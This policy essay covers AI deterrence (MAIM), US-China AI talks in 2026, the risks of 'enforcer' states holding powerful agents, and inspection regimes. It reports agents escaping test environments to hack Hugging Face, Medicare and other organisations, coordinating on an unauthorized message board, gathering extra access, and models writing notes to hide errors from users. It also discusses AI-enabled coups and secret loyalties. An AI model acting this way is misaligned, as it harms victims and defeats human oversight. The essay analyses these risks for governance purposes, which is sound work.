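Wang also co-wrote the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and a third author. The paper bases stability on the threat of attack. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate.

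Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to stop a rival from building a superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival controls it, other states may be at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone may die. They also think that stopping the project would be fairly easy, because AI development depends on large data centres, power supplies and staff whom spies can recruit. A state could begin with espionage, then secretly sabotage training runs, then launch overt cyberattacks on chips or power stations. If all this failed, it could bomb the data centres. On this argument, no state tries to build a superintelligence, because each knows what the others can do to stop it.

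Sabotage would reduce *q* in the repeated game. A state that had fallen behind in AI could still punish the leader if it acted before the leader's system could defend itself. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers, but they suggest that governments make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities, and perhaps letting AI systems carry out inspections without revealing secrets.

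MAIM depends on noticing a dangerous project in time. In a 2025 essay on its "observability problem", the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that watching chips and data centres could miss an improvement in algorithms, which might turn an ordinary facility into a threat. Misreading an innocent project as a threat would also be dangerous. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence does not need perfect observation, because a serious bid for superintelligence would involve many people and enormous facilities, and foreign intelligence services can penetrate both. This argument is plausible for today's largest projects, but it weakens as automated research reduces the number of people who need to know about a project.

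Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worried about escalation. A nuclear power can wait because it threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, based on a guess about what a computer program will soon be able to do. The rival might treat a strike on its data centres as the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the incentive to sabotage comes from superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They would prefer governments to discuss sabotage in advance and begin with milder measures. This is a fair reply, but open discussion may also encourage officials to prepare attacks they would otherwise have considered unthinkable.

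Setting red lines is also difficult. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence, argued that deterrence would need clear limits that come early enough for states to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would focus on the point when AI systems carry out AI research without people and improve themselves rapidly. They expect talks between governments to make the line more precise. But automation advances gradually. If agents do 80 percent of a laboratory's research this month and 85 percent the next, there is no obvious day for a rival to object, and waiting for 100 percent could leave it too little time to act.

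MAIM may stop either power from building a superintelligence, but it is not a condominium, because it includes no joint decisions and no duty to defend anyone else. A country that cannot sabotage a foreign data centre gets no deterrent of its own. Destroying a data centre also does little against a finished model if someone has already copied it elsewhere.

MAIM would pose a particular problem for an enforcer, because a standing general agent that could expel rogue agents from foreign networks could also be used to attack those networks. If the United States built one to protect the world, China could easily see it as the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter. The two governments could avoid this by controlling the agent jointly and requiring both to approve its use, but then either could block a defence against its own rogue agents.

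### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The two governments agreed to something much more modest in September. After Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two sides to tell each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not say what would count as an incident.

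The American government also ruled out going much further. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He objected to a worldwide system of control, which differs from rule by two powers. But joint rule would also have to limit American developers, which the administration has been reluctant to do even at home.

In October the American broadcaster VOA asked several experts how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus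 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks.

A government has a reason to report an accident quickly through the channel, so that the other side does not mistake it for an attack. It has no such reason to report a deliberate attack, or a secret project that breaks an agreement. The channel could therefore reduce the danger of a misunderstanding without making cheating easier to detect.

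In a public speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

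### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Washington was trying to hold back China's AI industry just before the two countries discussed how to manage AI together.

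Bessent described the main result the next day in two different ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first said that the leaders agreed to have humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The difference matters for defence because software that disconnects an infected military computer in two seconds would break the first rule but probably not the second.

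VOA reports that neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks. China's more general account said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The same report says Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's version is accurate, the Shenzhen agreement extended that principle to other military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

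Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". This was a change for a president who had resisted regulating AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he did not specify what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, though the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

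| What joint control would need | What the two governments had announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A common rule on who may build or hold powerful agents | None; "joint guardrails" promised without details |
| A way to see cheating | A channel for reporting incidents, with no public threshold |
| An agreed response to cheating | None |
| Joint action against agents built elsewhere | None |
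| Control over allies and their companies | No joint policy |

In Bull's terms, the two powers have begun to manage their relations with each other, but they have not agreed to jointly use their power over anyone else. A treaty council led by both would be a much larger step. The Cold War hotline opened in 1963, five years before the NPT, so an emergency channel can come before joint rules. By 1968, though, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb and had largely accepted that neither could disarm the other.

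The United States and China have not reached that point. VOA reported in October that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the September agreement might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On that view, an enforcer's agents would serve partly to defend against China, which leaves little room for China as a fellow enforcer.

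## When the holders' own agents or leaders are the danger

If the United States will not share the job of enforcer with China, the most likely enforcers are American agencies and the companies that build their agents. Everyone else would be denied these agents and would have to trust the enforcers with them. That trust could prove misplaced in four ways. An agent could escape its operators' control. The operators could use it to seize power. Outsiders could steal it. Or an enforcer could keep its agents secure and obedient but gradually extend their mission beyond defence. Choosing honest holders helps mainly against a seizure of power, because honest people can also lose control of an agent or have it stolen.

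### Agents that escaped control in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on hacking exercises in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for a way to cheat on the exercises. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages. 93 percent of the exercises they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents rarely gave up.

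The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed.

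An internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards of the public models, got into a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved some non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Its task was to research medical spending, not to test security. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

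After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, which were also hacking exercises, Claude models had entered the systems of a total of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the test environment. The oldest of the three models involved recognized in its written reasoning that a target was real and kept attacking, while the newest stopped. Anthropic found this mildly encouraging but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

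Google's Gemini model also entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The site called this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest case dates from April.

| Victim | Date of the breach | How the developer found out | When the developer told the victim | When the public learned of the developer's role |
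|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | A security alert on 19 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | A review of old records, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three organizations entered by Claude models | From April | A review of old records, 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |

Of the victims in the table, only Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion before the developer got in touch.

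A government would probably trust these developers first, and most of the breaches happened while they were measuring a dangerous ability before releasing a model, as a responsible holder should. An enforcer would have to do more of this testing. Its agents would need to be good at working in unfamiliar systems, and the enforcer could not fully measure that skill with the usual safeguards on.

Having few holders does not help much if they run many agents. Six runs in 141,006 ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, if five enforcers each ran a million tests, about 210 of those tests would end in a break-in. The rate is a poor forecast because it came from a faulty set-up that Anthropic has stopped using, but even a much lower rate would produce some incidents at that scale.

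A holder also can't rely on its agents to admit mistakes. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions to their working notes to hide errors or misbehaviour from the user. This was one of six further problems that OpenAI disclosed in September. OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

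### Tracing an agent to its owner

People who favour a small group of holders can reply that an escaped agent is easier to trace when there are few places to look. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in a day after its own alarm was raised, then shut down and encrypted the prototype. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI went public. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and was using about 7,000 chips to search its records for more. If a stranger had run the same agents on a downloaded open-weight model, Hugging Face might still not know whose they were, and nobody could have withdrawn the model.

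This is an advantage only if the holder looks for incidents and reports them. OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack when it asked for some login credentials to be revoked and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but took another four weeks to email the agency. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

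The holder can also limit what outsiders find out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. The first unauthorized message was sent on 12 May, before that period. METR has since argued that investigators need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without that access, outsiders may know which company owned an agent but not why it misbehaved or whether it will do so again.

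### A coup that needs fewer people

Anyone who seizes power illegally normally needs help from soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 the plotters who tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs those people to cooperate.

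Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could become possible. The head of a government or company could deploy AI systems that follow his orders even when they are illegal. Someone could secretly train a system to serve him while it appears to serve everybody, and the system could pass this loyalty on to the successors it helps build. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

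A two-tier regime would deliberately give the enforcer exclusive access to powerful agents. A general who plans a coup usually has to reckon with other generals, and a chief executive who plans one has to reckon with rival companies. But the people who might resist an enforcer would have nothing comparable to its agents. The enforcer's duty to defend others would also give it a legitimate reason to keep agents that can enter other people's networks, so preparations for a coup could look like ordinary work.

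Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems, including those their own staff use, to refuse to help with coups. Auditors would look for secret loyalties in these systems, and tighter security would make it harder for anyone to insert them. Developers would disclose what their systems can do and share the strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. The proposal to share capabilities conflicts with the purpose of a two-tier regime, although an enforcer state could partly satisfy it by giving its legislature and courts their own agents.

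Each safeguard has weaknesses. Whoever controls a model's training can train the refusal out. A rule against coups requires someone to define a coup, which is hardest when two people both claim to be the lawful president. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, critics suggested that people might use the safeguards to install their own allies.

A more basic objection is that a measure against coups could make it easier for AI systems to take power, for instance by giving more people access to dangerous models. Suppose, using invented figures, that wider sharing lowers the chance of a human coup from 5 to 3 percent but raises the chance of an AI takeover by half a percentage point. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should accept that trade, but someone who thinks a coup is only one-tenth as bad should reject it, because a tenth of two points is less than half a point.

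The two dangers also overlap. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a person attempting a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power for him and can't easily have people supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then keep the power. This makes exclusive access more worrying even for someone who mainly fears loss of control.

This mechanism is still a forecast. Agents can already do much of the work in hacking, but a government still needs soldiers and police to hold a capital city. The risk depends on how far AI replaces them and on whether the enforcer's armed forces accept systems that obey one person.

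### Theft by states

A state that cannot build an enforcer's agent may try to steal its weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. In 2024 the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five levels of protection against such theft. A developer at the highest level could stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND judged that developers could not yet reach that level and would need help from national security agencies to do so. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, its standard covered theft by most criminals and hackers but not by state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

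Both assessments are older than the models of 2026, and developers have had time to improve. OpenAI said in August that it was tightening control over access to its weights. But in the July incident, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents turned back to the company's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. This suggests that a state with similar agents might get far into a leading laboratory before anyone responded, though it doesn't prove that an intruder could have copied a model, because the cluster supported test environments.

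Ordinary carelessness can also expose secrets. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes how Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public in March 2026 and, five days later, accidentally published the source code of its programming tool. Neither leak involved model weights, which companies usually guard more closely, so the leaks are weak evidence about theft by a state.

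Stolen nuclear technology has helped one excluded state get the bomb. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch supplier to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, and took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Pakistan still needed years to build the machines and enrich enough uranium. Someone who stole an AI agent's weights could run it as soon as they had the chips, and could ignore any limits the enforcer had accepted.

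### A defensive mission that grows

An enforcer could also become dangerous without any accident, theft or bad faith. In September 2001 the US Congress authorized force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks and those who had harboured them. In 2014 the government relied on the same law to fight Islamic State, which had by then split from al-Qaeda. Officials had a legal argument for the extension, but probably few members of Congress had such a war in mind when they voted.

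An enforcer's mandate could grow in a similar way. Suppose it is allowed to remove rogue agents from foreign networks. It will do this faster if it monitors those networks constantly, and it will have fewer agents to remove if it deletes the tools people use to build them. It could prevent still more by disabling a foreign laboratory that might one day build such agents. Each step serves the original purpose, but by the end the enforcer is deciding what research other countries may do.

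Agents can also expand their tasks. OpenAI reports that in July some of its agents stopped working on their exercises and began collecting information and access that might be useful to the group. A mandate with an expiry date and a short list of permitted actions would restrain both the enforcer and its software, but someone other than the enforcer would have to decide whether to renew it.

### A few holders or many

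| Failure | With a few holders | With many holders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Fewer operators to make mistakes; agents are easier to trace | More careless operators, but more victims can defend themselves |
| Abuse | Fewer people can attempt it; little stands in their way | More crime and terrorism, but rivals can resist a seizure of power |
| Theft | Fewer targets, each worth more effort; few can match the thief | More targets, but a stolen copy gives less of an advantage |
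| Mission growth | Likelier, because few can push back | Less likely, because no holder polices the rest |

The Hugging Face incident is a strong reason not to leave excluded parties defenceless. According to OpenAI (2026), by the time it contacted Hugging Face, the company's security staff and agents had stopped the intrusion and were investigating it with their own open-source models. A ban that covered those agents would have weakened the victim against a holder. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI. His company's business depends on open models, but the models had worked in this case.

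More holders would still mean more people who might misuse an agent. Suppose each of *n* holders has a yearly chance *a* of attempting to seize power, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The expected number of successes per year is *n* × *a* × *s*. With five holders, *a* at 2 percent and *s* at 50 percent, that number is 0.05. It is the same with fifty holders if *a* doesn't change and rivals cut *s* to 5 percent. Adding holders therefore makes everyone safer only if it reduces each attempt's chance of success by a larger factor than it increases the number of attempts.

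Rivals with their own agents might be able to counter a coup or a cyberattack, because they can fight back while it is happening. They could do much less about an engineered virus that had already begun to spread. The case for restricting agents to a few holders is therefore strongest for agents that could help make biological weapons, and weakest for agents that mainly protect computers.

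## Inspecting the holders

However many holders a regime has, everyone else needs evidence of what they do with their agents. A holder could owe this evidence to its own citizens, to the other holders or to the states it excludes, and each group would have different concerns. American voters might want to know whether an American agent obeys American law. China would want to know whether the agent is helping to train a stronger successor, and a country without agents would want to know whether the agent is already inside its networks.

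### Inspections for the excluded, invitations from the holders

In the nuclear regime, inspectors check the states without nuclear weapons more thoroughly than the states with them. Each state without them signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material on its territory. The state declares its stocks, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements instead. Each state gives the agency a list of civil facilities, the agency chooses a few to inspect, and the state can take a facility off the list. The American offer excludes activities that directly concern national security.

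These offers began as a response to a complaint about fairness, not as a way to verify disarmament. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open civil plants in the United States to the same inspectors. This met part of the complaint but did little for anyone's security, since a state with thousands of warheads gains almost nothing by secretly diverting enough plutonium for one more.

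Nobody verifies Article VI's promise to negotiate disarmament either. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed ways for inspectors to monitor material from dismantled warheads, but the two governments never put them into practice. Even if inspectors caught a nuclear-weapon state breaking a rule, they could do little about it. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain that the IAEA can only refer a violation to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

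### Destroying stocks in front of inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, put the heavier burden on the states that had the weapons. Because the ban applies to every member, those states had to declare their stocks, destroy them while international inspectors watched, and pay for both the destruction and the inspections. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents in total. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline.

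Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could confirm only that states had destroyed the weapons they declared. In September 2017 the convention's inspection body confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared, and Britain blamed the Russian government. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

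An AI regime could copy the principle that whoever has the most dangerous systems admits the most inspectors and pays for them. Having inspectors watch an agent being deleted would be less useful, because another copy might survive. An enforcer would also keep some of its agents, so inspections would have to continue for as long as it had them.

### Counting warheads under covers

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other up to 18 times a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts covered its warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. They learned how many warheads the missile carried but not how they were designed. An earlier treaty, START I, went further at some missile factories, where the other side's inspectors were present day and night and checked every vehicle big enough to carry a restricted item.

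The arrangement failed in stages. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. It suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Wasil and colleagues note that both governments promised to keep within the treaty's limits, but that their compliance was harder to confirm without inspections. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the limits and the right to inspect lapsed. Each country can still count the other's missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile.

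Reciprocity gave each side a reason to admit the other's inspectors, because refusing them meant losing its own access. An excluded state could not make the same threat against an enforcer, because it would have no agents for the enforcer to inspect. It would have to insist on access before giving up the right to build agents, while it still had something to bargain with.

### What inspectors would need to know about agents

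An enforcer could comply with one limit while breaking another, so inspectors would need several kinds of evidence.

| What others need to know | How inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents are running | Chip registry; monitoring of each data centre's workload | Agents on unregistered chips |
| What the agents can do | Tests by evaluators who work on site | A stronger model that nobody shows them, or one that recognizes a test |
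| What they are used for | Activity logs; incident reports | Unlogged missions; incidents the holder has not noticed |
| Whether they help build successors | Checks for training runs; interviews with researchers | Small experiments and work on algorithms |
| Whether copies have left | Network logs; security tests; whistleblowers | A copy that left before the logging began |

Chips are the easiest of these to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common in AI data centres, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical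 access to them. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Sixteen chips is a sensible limit for training. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, though they could reach 10²² in about a week. But eight H100s can run a finished model such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could run two copies of a model that size. A two-tier regime that limited how many agents an enforcer could run would need a much lower threshold and many more inspections.

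Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run will not solve its puzzle in time. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the owner's secrets, but the auditor cannot tell a banned task from a permitted one.

A more ambitious check would establish which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given response. Inspectors could use such proofs to confirm that an enforcer was running the agent that evaluators had tested, without seeing the agent's parameters. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,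 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead per chip at about 72 times that of simply running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Proving one response in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, would add only about 7 percent. Even so, a proof that the approved agent wrote an attack program does not show whom the program attacked, and a holder could leave its secret agents out of the scheme.

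For this reason, most proposals combine technical checks with human sources. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify AI agreements. Three relied on chips or devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They cautioned that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. People can reveal things that no device is designed to detect, such as an unregistered building or an order to delete logs. But there will be fewer potential whistleblowers if agents take over the staff's work.

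### Twenty visits to a hundred sites

Suppose a holder declares 100 sites, one of them is in breach, and inspectors visit 20 at random. They have a 20 percent chance of visiting the site in breach. If five sites are in breach, the chance of missing all five is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 32 percent, so the inspectors have about a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one. Repeated inspections also improve the odds. If inspectors draw a fresh random sample of 20 from all 100 sites each year, they have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of visiting a single offending site within five years.

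These figures assume that inspectors recognize a breach when they visit. If they miss half of the breaches, the chance of catching a single site in a year falls from 20 to 10 percent. A holder with an hour's notice might delete a banned agent or move it to another data centre, whereas a country can't hide a reactor that quickly. Inspectors would therefore need to be on site permanently or have logs that the holder could not alter.

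The figures also don't apply to undeclared sites. Inspectors who visited all 100 declared sites would still miss a breach at an undeclared 101st, and a cheater has every reason to choose such a place. If there is a 90 percent chance that the banned agents are at an undeclared site, the inspectors' overall chance of finding them is only 2 percent. Visiting more declared sites would help little, so the money might be better spent on tracing chips and electricity use. Outsiders can also help. Wasil and colleagues describe how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found violations.

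### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside experts, known as embedded evaluators, who are the nearest thing AI has to resident inspectors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally, and they can depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in internal testing.

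On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design.

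METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

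An earlier METR project shows what outsiders can learn with good access. Over 11 weeks, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR also learned of three models that Anthropic had trained between July and October but not released. A rival holder would want this kind of evidence, which counting chips could not provide.

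METR did not always accept Anthropic's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers could not fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say so and to publish its main conclusions about risk.

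OpenAI's programme is newer and narrower. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, due to start in early December, in which its staff will not have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

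Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The programme is also voluntary, so OpenAI could end it.

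### What the accord and the laws require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in late September, is voluntary too. In it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to have independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements support that commitment. If they do, a company can satisfy the accord while giving evaluators much less access than Anthropic gives METR.

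California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is binding and requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. But it does not require an outside audit, and it defines incidents narrowly. Theft of model parameters or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without either. The theft of an agent could therefore go unreported if the agent had not yet hurt anyone. The state has other ways to act, and in November it sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

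The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more access. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess their risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can demand documents, examine the models and impose fines. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act asks companies to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's parameters, within five days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the Californian law and the European code.

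None of these laws was written with enforcers in mind. The EU's Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which would probably cover a government agency's defensive agents. A state like California has little authority over the Pentagon. Outsiders would then have the least information about government agents of this kind, even though they had the most reason to fear them.

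### Protecting defensive secrets

Holders can object that inspection would weaken the defence it is supposed to check. An attacker who knew which flaws an enforcer's agents had found but not repaired, or which networks they were watching, would know where to strike. Governments have also used inspections as cover for spying. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Attackers can also steal from honest inspectors. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

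A similar objection has blocked inspections before. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about companies' proprietary information. The convention still has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, a party to the convention, ran a biological weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors revealed it.

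Much of what outsiders want to know about AI agents would not help an attacker. An enforcer can reveal how many chips it has, or admit that someone has stolen a copy of its agent, without disclosing any unrepaired software flaws. It could also publish the records of a mission after the owners of the affected software have fixed the flaws. When the information is sensitive, inspectors can sometimes get an answer without seeing the evidence, as arms inspectors did when they counted covered warheads.

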